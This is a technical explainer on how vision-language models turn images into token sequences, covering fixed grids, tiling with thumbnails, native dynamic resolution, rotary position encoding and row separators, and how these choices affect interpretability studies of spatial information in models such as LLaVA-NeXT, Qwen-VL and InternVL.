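# How image resolution, tiling and visual position encoding change the spatial mechanisms of vision-language models

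## How an image becomes a sequence of tokens, and how researchers trace location in it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read receipts, describe photographs and operate software by finding the right button on a screen. Many of these tasks depend on location, such as which cup is on the left or which row of a table a number belongs to. Location is awkward for a VLM because the component that writes the answer is a language model, which processes a one-dimensional sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The image must also be turned into a sequence of tokens. Some models shrink every image to one size, some cut it into pieces, and some keep it close to its original size. A finding about where one model stores an object's position may therefore depend on how that model prepares its images, and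 may not hold for another model.

### Encoder, connector and language model

*Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline that most VLMs share. A vision encoder extracts features from the image, a connector maps them into the language model's input space, and the language model processes them along with the text.

The encoder is usually a vision transformer (ViT). It cuts the image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels on a side, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between patches. The network computes a query vector for the receiving patch and a key vector for each patch that might supply information, and how closely the query and key match determines how much information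 moves. Each layer has many attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel. Developers usually start from a pretrained encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, trained to match images with captions.

In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the connector is a small two-layer perceptron that processes each patch vector separately, which preserves the arrangement in rows and columns. Other connectors also merge neighbouring patches. Each output vector is a visual token that represents a small region of the image, and the rows and columns of these tokens form the token grid. LLaVA then places the visual tokens in front of the question, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, and the language model processes them with the same layers that it applies to words. The language model contains most of the parameters. For the 7B version of LLaVA-NeXT,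 the successor to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA (2024) lists 303.5 million parameters in the encoder, 21 million in the connector and 6.74 billion in the language model.

### Three ways of handling image size

LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses a fixed grid. Every image has to fit the 336×336-pixel square that the model's CLIP encoder accepts, the largest size available for CLIP. The paper also gives a rough estimate of the effect of resolution alone. Replacing a 224-pixel encoder with the 336-pixel one raised the score on GQA, a benchmark of short questions about scenes, from 50.3 to 51.4, and lowered the score on the conversational benchmark MM-Vet from 30.8 to 30.3. Adding GQA's own training questions then raised the GQA score to 62.0. That increase overstates the skill gained, since the model had now trained on images from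 that dataset, but it shows that a difference in training data can easily outweigh a difference in resolution when comparing model families.

An encoder built for one image size cannot directly take a larger image. The common remedy was to stretch its position information to the new size and retrain it on a large set of image-text pairs, which again produced a model with one fixed size. In a variant called LLaVA-1.5-HD, Liu and colleagues tried a method that needs less training. They cut the image into tiles of the size the encoder already accepted, encoded each tile separately and joined the results into one large grid. They also added the features of a shrunken copy of the whole image, the thumbnail, which supplies global context and reduces the harm from cutting the image up. With the same amount of training data, the 13B model with tiles scored 3.9 points higher than the one without on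 VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users, and 1.8 higher on the general benchmark VQAv2. It scored 0.6 lower on ScienceQA and about 31 lower on MME, where the model without tiles scored 1,531. The comparison changes tiling and resolution together, so it cannot separate their effects.

LLaVA-NeXT's standard input is a set of image tiles plus a thumbnail, and its AnyRes scheme sets the tile layout based on the image's shape. The InternVL models work similarly but use larger tiles of 448×448 pixels.

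Native dynamic resolution removes the fixed square input size. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-VL*, changed the encoder to accept images of any resolution and turn them into a variable number of patches. A small network after the encoder then compresses each 2×2 block of patches into one visual token, so a large photograph produces many more tokens than an icon.

Enlarging the input image changes the token count much more under some schemes than others. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 InternVL and Qwen models on high-resolution benchmarks at several preset image sizes. InternVL chooses a layout of at most twelve tiles by matching the image's shape, and uses its area only to break ties. Raising the size from 224 to 2,048 pixels therefore left the number of tiles unchanged for 70.2% of the questions, and the token count within a group of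 runs typically varied by a factor of only 1.22. In the Qwen models, the same change multiplied the token count by 34 to 88.

This matters for anyone who varies resolution as an experiment. In Qwen the manipulation changes the sharpness of the image and the length of the sequence at once; in InternVL it often changes only the sharpness. Zhao and colleagues also fitted a law for the error rate L,

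L(N, R) = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β,

where N is the size of the language model, R the number of visual tokens, e∞ the error that remains at any scale, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. For Qwen the exponent β had a median of 0.17. For InternVL nine of twelve fits ran into the upper limit of the search, which was 10. It would be wrong to read this as a sign that InternVL profits more from each extra token. As the paper itself points out, a token count that barely moves cannot pin down how fast the error falls.

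### One image, seven token counts

An 896×896-pixel image is a convenient test case because its side is divisible by 14, 16 and 448. *VTCBench* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this size for the same reason in its tests of how well VLMs read long texts rendered as images. The table shows how many tokens the image occupies in seven models. Its last column gives the number of original-image pixels that one visual token covers along one side.

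| Model | Input to the encoder | Token grid | Row separators | Total | Pixels per token side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 896×896 | 16×16 | none | 256 | 56 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336×336 | 24×24 | none | 576 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 896×896 | 28×28 | none | 784 | 32 |
| Qwen2-VL | 896×896 | 32×32 | none | 1,024 | 28 |
| InternVL-3.5 | four tiles and a thumbnail, 448×448 each | five of 16×16 | none | 1,280 | 28 (tiles), 56 (thumbnail) |
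| LLaVA-NeXT | four tiles and a thumbnail, 336×336 each | 48×48 and 24×24 | 48 | 2,928 | 18.7 (tiles), 37.3 (thumbnail) |
| Pixtral | 896×896 | 56×56 | 56 | 3,192 | 16 |

LLaVA-1.5 splits each 336-pixel side of an image into 24 patches of 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. In their Qwen2-VL report, Wang and colleagues give the example of a 224×224 image, which yields 16×16 patches. Merging reduces these to 64 tokens, and two markers at the beginning and end bring the total to 66. By the same arithmetic, the larger 896×896 image gives 4,096 patches and 1,024 visual tokens, or 1,026 with the markers. Qwen3-VL uses 16-pixel patches, so the same image gives 56×56 patches and 784 tokens after merging.

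The VTCBench appendix gives the token counts for Gemma and InternVL. Gemma 3, Google's open model, resizes every image to 896×896 and averages over blocks of 4×4 patches, leaving 256 tokens per image. In InternVL-3.5, each tile takes 256 tokens. A square image fits layouts of 1×1, 2×2 and 3×3 tiles equally well, so the choice depends on area. Four tiles plus the thumbnail take 1,280 tokens.

LLaVA-NeXT turns a square image of 896 pixels a side into 2,928 tokens. The configuration in Hugging Face's *LLaVA-NeXT* documentation sets 576 tokens per encoded view and permits a 672×672 canvas, to which this image is resized. The model code in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, puts the thumbnail's 576 tokens first. It then joins the grids of the four tiles into one grid of 2,304 tokens, removes any rows or columns that cover only padding, and adds a learned separator vector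 at the end of each remaining row, which makes 48 separators for this image. Papers often give a lower number. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), for instance, counts at most 2,880 visual tokens in five groups of 576, which leaves out the 48 separators.

Mistral AI's Pixtral encodes images at native resolution in 16-pixel patches, without merging them. An image divided into 56 rows of 56 patches therefore produces 3,136 visual tokens. Pixtral also adds a marker token after each row, the last of which also marks the end of the image, bringing the total to 3,192.

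The model that uses the most tokens for the picture produces over twelve times as many as the one that uses the fewest. But token count is a poor measure of detail. LLaVA-NeXT first shrinks the image to 56% of its pixels, yet produces almost three times as many tokens as Qwen2-VL. Gemma 3 encodes all the pixels, then averages the resulting vectors into far fewer.

Some visual tokens add no new information. When InternVL-3.5 processes a page of dense text, a fifth of the tokens go to a thumbnail too blurred to read. Zhao and colleagues suspect in VTCBench that this contributes to the model's poor results there. With two text tokens rendered for every visual token, the 8B version found 15.0% of the planted facts in the shortest texts, against 85.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Part of the handicap comes from the set-up, which counts the thumbnail's tokens in that ratio, so InternVL's tiles had to carry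 2.5 text tokens per visual token. The thumbnail plausibly contributes to the seventy-point gap but is probably not the main cause, because this extra load is modest and the two models also differ in their encoders, language models and training data.

### Which scheme current open models use

All three schemes are still in use. Native dynamic resolution is the most common among the recent open models that VTCBench sorts by image handling, including the Qwen-VL series, Kimi-VL from Moonshot AI, and GLM-4.1V. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a SigLIP-2 encoder trained further on images of varying sizes. InternVL-3.5 still uses tiles and a thumbnail. Llama 4, from Meta, also cuts images into tiles. Its image processor in MaxText, an open-source training library, lists every rectangular layout up to a maximum number of tiles and picks a resolution from that list. Gemma 3 still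 uses the fixed square.

These labels no longer describe the whole path from image to language model. Qwen3-VL also uses DeepStack, which feeds visual features into several layers of the language model as well as its input. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares three versions. In the original DeepStack, the input holds one 336-pixel view of the whole image, and later layers receive crops from a canvas twice as wide and high. For a square photograph, these crops provide four times as many tokens as the input view, with finer detail. In Qwen3-VL, the features sent to later layers have the same grid and number of tokens as the input but come from different encoder layers. IBM's Granite also adds no tokens or input resolution at the later layers. DeepStack-style models therefore differ in whether the later layers receive any new spatial detail.

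Models that handle image size differently also differ in other components. *Counting Circuits* (2026), an interpretability paper on how VLMs count objects, compares LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, which differ in their encoders, connectors and ways of building visual tokens. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, restricts much of the attention inside its encoder to local windows. If a spatial experiment succeeds in LLaVA-1.5 and fails in Qwen2.5-VL, image resolution is one of several possible causes.

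### How position enters the network

Attention by itself does not take order into account, so shuffling the patches would not change the attention score between any two of them. Developers have to supply position separately, and in a VLM they do so in both the encoder and the language model.

CLIP-style encoders use absolute position embeddings. During training, the encoder learns a table with one vector for each location in the patch grid, and it adds the matching vector to each patch at its input. Two identical patches of blue sky, one at row 1, column 1 and the other at row 1, column 20, therefore enter the network as different vectors. A 24×24 encoder has no vector for a twenty-fifth row, which is why LLaVA-1.5 needs a fixed square input. Tiling gets around this limit, but each tile passes through the encoder with the same table, so the upper left patch of every tile receives the same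 vector. That vector encodes the patch's position within the tile but not the tile's position in the image. For Qwen2-VL, Wang and colleagues replaced the table with a two-dimensional form of rotary embedding.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) is also the usual method in language models, there in a one-dimensional form. Each token has a position number in the sequence. Take a query q at position m and a key k at position n, and split both vectors into pairs of coordinates. RoPE rotates each pair (x, y) of the query by the angle mθ:

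(x, y) → (x cos mθ − y sin mθ, x sin mθ + y cos mθ)

It rotates the matching pair of the key by nθ. The speed θ differs from pair to pair. A common choice is θⱼ = 10,000^(−2j/d) for pair j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where d is the length of the vector. With this choice, the first pair turns by one radian (about 57°) per position and the last pairs hardly turn at all.

The attention score is the dot product of the rotated vectors. Write R(a) for a rotation by the angle a. Moving a rotation from one side of a dot product to the other reverses its direction, so for each pair

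(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · R((n − m)θ)k = |q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ),

where φ is the angle between the two pairs before any rotation. Only the difference m − n remains. If both tokens move a hundred places down the sequence, the score stays the same. The formula covers the rotation alone, however. The contents of q and k can still carry absolute location, for instance from the encoder's position table, and a VLM may draw on either source.

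The effect of one-dimensional RoPE on an image depends on how the grid becomes a sequence. Software normally reads the grid row by row. In a grid with C columns, the token in row r and column c (counting from zero) gets the position rC + c. Its neighbour to the right is one position away, and its neighbour below is C positions away. This vertical distance is 24 in LLaVA-1.5, 49 in the tile grid of LLaVA-NeXT with its separators, and 57 in Pixtral. Without a separator, the last token of a row comes directly before the first token of the next, although the two lie on opposite edges of the image.

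This flattening loses no information as long as the grid's width is known, but it changes what a head has to learn. On a grid that is always 24 columns wide, "24 positions back" means "directly above" in every image, and a head can specialize in that offset. When widths vary, the same offset corresponds to different spatial relations. In the fastest-turning pair of coordinates, one step down a 24-column grid is a rotation of 24 radians, or three full turns plus 295°, while on a 32-column grid it is five full turns plus 33°. One step to the right is 57° on both. Qwen2-VL avoids this problem with M-RoPE, which gives each token separate indices for time, height and width. The causal mask, which most language models use to let a token receive information only from earlier ones, creates a second asymmetry, because the lower of two vertical neighbours can receive information from the upper one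 but not the reverse.

### Four tools for tracing location

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors at a given layer. They record the vectors for many images, label them with a property such as "the object is in the left half", fit the classifier and test it on new images. Success shows that a weighted sum of the vector's components can recover the property at that layer, but not that the model uses it. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a nonlinear form. Spatial probes can also score well by recognizing content, since skies tend to be at the top of photographs and floors at the bottom, unless the experimenter shows the same objects in different positions.

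Activation patching tests whether an internal vector affects a model's answer. The researcher runs the model on two images, say one with a cup to the left of a plate and one with the cup to its right, copies a vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer flips. A flip shows that the vector can change the answer in that setting. The more closely the two images match in everything else, the more confidently the researcher can attribute the flip to the cup's position. The absence of a flip shows little if the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. In Qwen3-VL, for example, replacing the visual tokens at the input doesn't change the features that enter at later layers. Patching also requires a corresponding vector in the other run for each vector replaced, and two images with different token grids don't provide one for every token.

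In attention knockout, researchers set the attention from one group of tokens to another to zero over a range of layers and measure how far accuracy falls. A large fall shows that the output depended on those connections, provided that blocking the same number of random connections does less harm. If accuracy does not fall, the blocked tokens may still have held the information, since it could have travelled through other tokens or been passed on before the blocked layers.

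An attribution map scores each visual token by its importance for an output, and researchers overlay the scores on the image as a heat map. The scores may come from attention weights, from gradients (how much the output would change if the token changed slightly) or from deleting parts of the input. Researchers can use the map to decide where to look, but to establish that the answer depended on a high-scoring region, they must remove that region and see the answer change.

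An attention map depends on which heads are used to compute it, as an experiment by Ma and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5-7B shows. At a chosen layer, they kept only the 16 visual tokens with the most attention and discarded the other 560. They ranked the tokens either by the usual average over all 32 heads in the layer or by only the six heads whose attention varied most sharply across the image. At the seventh layer, the model scored 13.7 points higher with the six-head selection on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture. The gap shrank in middle and deep layers, which Ma and colleagues attribute to visual tokens growing more alike as information spreads among them. If they are right, an attention map from a late layer is weak evidence about location even when it looks tidy, because by then a token may hold a good deal of information from outside its own patch of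 the image.

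## LLaVA-NeXT: a thumbnail and tiles that show the same scene twice

In LLaVA-NeXT, the language model receives every part of a photograph twice, once in the thumbnail and once in the tiles. A researcher looking for where the model encodes a cup's position therefore has two groups of visual tokens to examine. These groups come from different renderings of the photograph and lie hundreds or thousands of positions apart in the sequence. The evidence suggests that the information they hold only partly overlaps.

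### From photograph to sequence in AnyRes

AnyRes has a short list of canvases made of 336-pixel tiles and picks the one whose aspect ratio is closest to the image's. *HERO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists a 672×672-pixel square and vertical or horizontal strips of two or three tiles. LLaVA's announcement of the model also allows four-tile strips, which are 1,344 pixels long, so implementations seem to differ in the longest strip they accept.

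A photograph 1,200 pixels wide and 900 high has an aspect ratio of 1.33, which is closer to 1 than to 2, so AnyRes picks the square canvas. It shrinks the photograph to 672×504, adds 84 pixels of padding above and 84 below, and cuts the canvas into four tiles. An image smaller than its canvas goes through the same steps, except that AnyRes enlarges it, which adds no detail.

The thumbnail comes directly from the original photograph. Li and Zhang (2025) note in *ID-Align* that the high-resolution version often keeps the image's proportions, while the thumbnail generally does not. Here the whole photograph must fit a 336×336 square without padding, so a plate that stays round in the tiles becomes an upright oval in the thumbnail, a third taller than it is wide.

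The CLIP encoder then produces 576 patch vectors for each of the five squares, plus one summary vector, the CLS token, which gathers information from the whole square. The connector turns only the patch vectors into visual tokens. Because the encoder processes each tile separately, a token at the right edge of the upper left tile contains nothing from the upper right tile, even if a cup spans the border. A thumbnail token can contain information from anywhere in the photograph.

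Next, the software joins the four tile grids into one 48×48 grid and removes the padding. In the example, the 84 pixels of padding at the top and bottom each correspond to six rows of patches, so 36 of the 48 rows remain. Each row has 48 patch tokens and one separator, which makes 36 × 49 = 1,764 tokens, and the thumbnail brings the total to 2,340. The sequence contains the thumbnail first, then the large grid row by row, then the question. Because each row spans the full width of the canvas, the sequence switches between the left and right tiles every 24 visual tokens.

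The two grids don't always line up neatly. For a square photograph, one thumbnail token covers the same area as a 2×2 block of tile tokens. In the example, 24 thumbnail rows cover the same height as 36 tile rows, so one thumbnail token corresponds to one and a half rows and two columns. The general rule is simple once the padding is gone. Describe a point by its distance x from the left edge and y from the top, each as a fraction of the image's width or height. Then

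thumbnail token = (⌊24y⌋, ⌊24x⌋) and tile token = (⌊hy⌋, ⌊wx⌋),

where h and w are the remaining rows and columns of the large grid and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Li and colleagues fault earlier methods of discarding tokens for laying the thumbnail's attention map over the tiles although resizing and padding have shifted the two against each other.

### How far apart the two copies lie

For a square photograph without padding, the distance between the copies follows from the layout of the sequence. Count rows, columns and positions from zero. The thumbnail token in row r and column c has position 24r + c. The large grid begins at position 576, and each of its rows takes 49 positions including the separator, so the tile token in row R and column C has position 576 + 49R + C. The upper left token of the matching 2×2 block is at R = 2r and C = 2c. The distance is therefore

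(576 + 98r + 2c) − (24r + c) = 576 + 74r + c.

Each thumbnail token covers the same part of the image as a block of four tile tokens. The distance from the thumbnail token to the first token in its block is 576 positions in the upper left corner of the image and 2,301 positions for the last thumbnail token, at row 23 and column 23. The other three tokens in the block are 1, 49 and 50 positions further away.

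Since the distance between the copies varies across the image, an attention head cannot link them by learning one fixed offset, as it could for vertical neighbours on a grid of constant width. The copies don't share a position vector from the encoder either. The thumbnail token at row 6, column 6 received the vector for that location, while its counterpart received the vector for row 12, column 12 of the upper left tile. A head that links the copies has to rely on similar content or on some less direct use of position.

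Tokens that are close in the sequence can show distant parts of the scene. The first tile token shows the upper left corner and comes directly after the thumbnail token for the lower right corner. The thumbnail token for the upper left corner is 576 positions before it. Li and Zhang consider this a design flaw because they want each tile token to attend mainly to the thumbnail token that shows the same place.

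The thumbnail tokens come before the tile tokens, so under the causal mask the tile tokens can receive information from the thumbnail, but not the reverse. The thumbnail tokens therefore never gain the tiles' finer detail, however many layers the language model has.

### What RoPE does with the distance

Many descriptions of RoPE say that attention scores decay with distance. The original argument for this concerned an upper bound on the score, which tends to fall as query and key move apart. A falling upper bound does not force the score itself to fall. Li and Zhang work through a simple case in which queries and keys vary randomly around the averages μ_q and μ_k. With R_m standing for RoPE's rotation over a distance of m positions, the expected score is

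E[qᵀR_m k] = μ_qᵀ R_m μ_k.

If both averages are zero, the expected score is zero at every distance. With other averages, it can fall or rise with distance. An earlier paper had concluded from the zero-average case that RoPE has no built-in decay.

Li and Zhang therefore measured how attention scores change with distance in Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They ran 100 texts from Wikipedia articles through the model, sampled ten query-key pairs per layer, and recomputed each pair's score at increasing distances. The average score fell as distance grew. But the measurement used only text, and an average over random pairs can hide individual heads that link distant tokens well.

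Such heads are possible because some coordinate pairs rotate slowly. Each attention head in Vicuna-7B works with 64 pairs. When query and key point in the same direction before rotation, a pair still raises the score as long as it has turned by less than 90°. This holds for the 22 slowest pairs at a distance of 576 positions and for the 13 slowest at 2,301. The slowest pair turns by only 4° at the shorter distance and 15° at the longer one. A head that stores its content match in the 13 slowest pairs could connect the copies at either distance, so the decay makes the link harder to learn but does not rule it out.

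*Global Compression Commander* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined FastV, a method that ranks visual tokens by the attention they receive in an early layer of the language model. Later tokens received higher scores. When the researchers reversed the order of the tiles, the high scores stayed at the end of the sequence instead of moving with the content. This fits a preference for nearby tokens, although it doesn't show that RoPE alone causes this preference.

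Li and Zhang examine the link between the thumbnail and the tiles using attention maps of one example image. In shallow layers, attention from one region of the tiles fell on relevant parts of the thumbnail, but in deeper layers it fell on unrelated areas. These maps are weak evidence for a general claim, especially because late-layer attention is a poor guide to location.

### Two repairs that match the positions

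RoPE uses whatever position number the software assigns to a token, and that number need not match the token's place in the sequence. ID-Align keeps the usual numbers for the thumbnail tokens and gives each tile token the number of the thumbnail token that shows the same part of the image, so the positional distance between them is zero. The image also takes up a far shorter range of positions, which brings the question closer to all of it.

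Li and Zhang trained LLaVA-NeXT-style models with and without the change. With Vicuna and a CLIP encoder, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 64.57 to 65.39. The paper's headline gain is 6.09 points in relation reasoning, a category of the general benchmark MMBench that covers social, natural and physical relations. Questions about spatial relationships belong to another category, fine-grained perception across several objects, which also includes comparing attributes and recognizing actions. Scores in that category rose by 1.40 points. Logical reasoning fell by 1.69 points, although the paper's text says that every category improved.

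A second pair of models combined the language model Qwen2.5-7B with a SigLIP encoder. The average gain was smaller, at 0.31 points, and scores on two benchmarks fell by 0.39. Li and Zhang expected a weaker effect because RoPE rotates more slowly in Qwen2.5, which makes the model less sensitive to distance. The result is consistent with this explanation, but the encoder also changed, and differences this small could partly be due to chance in training.

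ID-Align matches the positions of the two copies and also shortens the range of positions. Comparing it with V2PE, which shortens the range by letting each visual token advance the position count by less than one, partly separates these two effects. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, ID-Align scored 57.68 on MMBench and V2PE scored 56.28, while V2PE did slightly better on VQAv2 and on a benchmark of text-rich images. But V2PE used steps of one half, which shortened the range much less than ID-Align did, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from matching.

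In *CoMemo*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) arrived at nearly the same idea, using the components and training data of InternVL-2. Their position encoding, RoPE-DHR, also gives each tile token the position of the matching thumbnail token. The full CoMemo model adds a memory path, a set of extra layers that give the language model direct access to the visual tokens. Another variant gives matching tokens neighbouring positions instead of identical ones, which keeps the copies close together while the range of positions stays long. The table shows average benchmark scores for the 2B models.

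| Positions of tile tokens | Memory path | Overall | General questions | Long context | Text and diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence order | no | 55.4 | 65.9 | 39.5 | 74.7 |
| Same as thumbnail | no | 56.7 | 69.2 | 42.0 | 72.9 |
| In sequence order | yes | 59.0 | 66.7 | 43.0 | 75.6 |
| Next to thumbnail | yes | 59.5 | 67.3 | 43.1 | 74.8 |
| Same as thumbnail | yes | 60.5 | 68.4 | 44.4 | 73.4 |

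In the first two rows, which give the cleanest comparison, shared positions helped with general questions and long inputs but hurt on images of text and diagrams. With the memory path in place, neighbouring positions raised the overall score by 0.5 and identical ones by another 1.0. The model in the third row also had no position information in its memory path, so the step to the fourth row changed more than the distance between copies. We therefore can't simply credit the 0.5 to matching and the 1.0 to shortening.

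A plausible explanation for the loss on text is that, with six tiles, an average of six tile tokens share one position, so RoPE gives the model no order among them. Losing that order matters much more for small print than for a patch of lawn. Liu and colleagues also attribute the loss to the compression of positions. But shared positions don't damage reading in every model. ID-Align's scores on its text-rich benchmark rose by 0.18 with Vicuna and 1.06 with Qwen2.5.

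### Whether the second copy is redundant

The thumbnail's pixels are nearly redundant, because the tiles show almost everything in it at a higher resolution. Its tokens are not redundant in the same way, because the encoder computes them from the whole scene but encodes each tile separately.

Li and colleagues tested what the tiles add by giving LLaVA-NeXT-7B the thumbnail and just one tile. They ranked the tiles by CLIP score, the similarity between a tile's summary vector and the question's text vector. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, the thumbnail alone scored 54.1. Adding the top-ranked tile raised this to 57.1, while adding the fourth-ranked tile instead lowered it to 53.0. The model scored 64.8 with all its tokens, so the top-ranked tile provided less than a third of the full improvement. On POPE, which asks whether objects are present in an image, the thumbnail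 alone scored 84.7, adding the top-ranked tile raised this to 87.1, and the full model scored 87.6.

The thumbnail is therefore nearly enough to tell whether the picture contains a dog, but far from enough to read a sign. The small loss from the fourth tile may come from irrelevant content, as Li and colleagues suggest, or from the unusual input, since AnyRes never produces a thumbnail with only one tile.

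Global Compression Commander (GlobalCom²) compared the thumbnail with the tiles in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The model did better on ScienceQA and MMBench with the thumbnail alone, and better on TextVQA and POPE with the tiles alone. When Liu and colleagues removed a single tile, performance fell 5.2% more on TextVQA, and 2.4% more on average, if it was the most important tile rather than the least important. This suggests that the thumbnail can't fully replace some tiles.

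Yet the model can lose many of its visual tokens with little loss of accuracy. GlobalCom² keeps more tokens from tiles whose regions receive more attention in the thumbnail, and within each tile it keeps the highest-scoring ones. LLaVA-NeXT-7B retained 98.5% of its average performance over eight benchmarks with half of the tokens, 96.7% with a quarter and 91.6% with a tenth. With a quarter of the tokens, its score rose from 86.5 to 87.6 on POPE but fell from 64.9 to 60.9 on TextVQA. With HERO, the token-dropping method that Li and colleagues based on their ranking of tiles, the model kept 40% of its tokens and scored 64.5 on TextVQA, almost the same as with all of them. On questions about charts, the score fell by 6.3 points for the 7B model and 11.8 for the 13B model.

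Similarly, in an earlier ablation by LLaVA (2024), raising the resolution helped more than adding tokens. The team recommended combining AnyRes with pooling, which merges neighbouring tokens to reduce their number.

These results don't show that the dropped tokens duplicated the ones that stayed. A token may be dispensable because it shows blank sky, or because no benchmark question concerns its region. On ScienceQA, GlobalCom² scored 68.7 with a tenth of the tokens, against 70.1 with all of them. Liu and colleagues found a similarly small change in another model and attributed it to questions that depend more on the language model's knowledge than on the picture. The encoder may also have moved the information elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that, in the later layers of CLIP's encoder, attention from the summary vector concentrates on a few background patches. When they kept only tokens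 like these in LLaVA-1.5, captions were better on the overall scene and worse on individual objects than with tokens from the objects. A background patch can thus hold information about the whole scene, and the matching patch in a tile may not hold the same information.

To test whether the copies can stand in for each other, one has to remove each of them alone and then both together. Let A(t, h) be the accuracy on questions about an object, where t is 1 if its thumbnail tokens are present and 0 if they are missing, and h is the same for its tile tokens. The copies are interchangeable for these questions if

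A(1, 0) ≈ A(0, 1) ≈ A(1, 1), while A(0, 0) is much lower.

If A(0, 0) is also high, the model didn't need the object's tokens. GlobalCom² compares three of these four cases, but for whole images rather than single objects. Its results suggest that the thumbnail and tiles are not fully interchangeable.

A finished model may depend on the thumbnail even if a model could learn to do without it. *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish, 2025) tested whether a model can learn this by training a separate model for each layout. The paper reproduced Monkey, an earlier tiling model, with a small SigLIP encoder and a 7B language model. The global view in the table is equivalent to a thumbnail.

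| Layout | Global view | GQA | TextVQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One resized image | – | 54.08 | 52.99 | 78.57 |
| 2×2 tiles | no | 50.80 | 39.83 | 81.86 |
| 2×2 tiles | yes | 54.20 | 49.96 | 81.53 |
| 3×3 tiles | no | 38.54 | 36.25 | 33.01 |
| 3×3 tiles | yes | 53.82 | 49.63 | 77.00 |

Training did not make up for the missing global view. Without it, the nine-tile model lost about 15 points on GQA, which includes many questions about how objects relate, and 44 on POPE. With four tiles, however, the POPE score was slightly higher without the global view, although Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues say that the view helped on every benchmark.

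These numbers may not hold for LLaVA-NeXT. Tiling lowered the TextVQA score in all four versions, even though tiles are meant to help with reading small text. The researchers suspect that concatenating the tiles' tokens was a poor way to combine them. With a better arrangement, the model might have needed the global view less. The next section explains how the language model recovers the layout from row separators and tile borders.

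### Editing an object that appears twice

Suppose the 1,200×900-pixel photograph shows a cup 200 pixels wide and high. The cup covers an area of 8×8 = 64 tokens in the tiles and about 4×5.3 ≈ 21 tokens in the thumbnail. If a researcher patches only the 64 tile tokens, the thumbnail still contains the original cup, so the model receives two conflicting versions of the scene.

If the answer still changes, the tile tokens overrode the thumbnail, which is good evidence that the model uses them. If it doesn't change, the model may not use the tile tokens, or it may use them but give more weight to the thumbnail. An experiment on LLaVA-1.5 doesn't have this ambiguity, because that model receives only one view of the image. The same edit could therefore succeed in LLaVA-1.5 and fail in LLaVA-NeXT even if both models used location in the same way.

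Editing the thumbnail at the input can also change the tile tokens in later layers, but editing the tiles cannot change the thumbnail tokens. A strong effect from editing the thumbnail may therefore have passed through the tile tokens. Researchers can check this with attention knockout, by blocking the tile tokens from attending to the thumbnail and repeating the edit.

A safer design uses four runs: one with neither copy edited, one with only the thumbnail copy edited, one with only the tile copy edited, and one with both edited. The coordinate rule given earlier shows which tokens to change, and two source images of the same shape will have matching grids. Editing the photograph before preprocessing changes both copies at once, so it gives a useful reference for how large the combined effect should be. The duplication also complicates attribution maps, because an object's score may be split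 between its copies. It motivates the InternVL-3.5 experiments discussed below, which remove thumbnail or tile tokens to see which the model needs.

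## Row separators and tile borders: how a flat sequence keeps its two-dimensional layout

When the width of the token grid varies from image to image, images of different shapes can produce the same number of visual tokens. Pixtral, which uses 16-pixel patches, produces 144 patch tokens both for a 192×192-pixel icon (12 rows of 12) and for a banner 256 pixels wide and 144 high (9 rows of 16).

The width of the grid determines which tokens lie above and below each other. Counting from zero, token 20 lies in row 1 of both images, at column 8 in the icon and column 4 in the banner. The token directly below it is number 32 in the icon and number 36 in the banner. If a model treated the banner as 12 tokens wide, a vertical doorpost would shift by four columns in each row and look diagonal.

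### A marker at the end of each row

A row separator after each row removes this ambiguity. The icon now takes 12 × 13 = 156 positions, with separators at 12, 25, 38 and so on. The banner takes 9 × 17 = 153, with separators at 16, 33, 50 and so on. The number of separators before a token gives its row, and its distance from the most recent separator gives its column.

A token in the first row comes before every separator, so under a causal mask it receives no information from them about the width of the grid. Even with separators, the distance in the sequence from a token to the one below it depends on the image, and is 13 positions in the icon and 17 in the banner.

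LLaVA-NeXT has the same ambiguity with ordinary photographs. The 1,200×900-pixel photograph from the previous section fills 36 rows of 48 tokens in the large grid, while an upright 900×1,200-pixel photograph on the same square canvas fills 48 rows of 36. Both grids contain 1,728 tokens, but with one separator per row they take 1,764 and 1,776 positions.

*InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced row separators for this reason. The model accepts up to 55 tiles of 336×336 pixels. It merges each 2×2 block of patches into one visual token, which leaves 12×12 tokens per tile, and joins the tiles into one large grid. It then adds a learned newline token after each row of the grid and another special token between the thumbnail and the grid.

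The number of separators depends on how the tiles are arranged. Nine tiles always contain 1,296 visual tokens, but they need 12 separators when placed side by side, 36 in a 3×3 square and 108 in a single column. If the thumbnail also has separators, the thumbnail and the token after it add 157 positions, so the totals for the three layouts are 1,465, 1,489 and 1,561. The last total matches the maximum that Dong and colleagues give for nine tiles.

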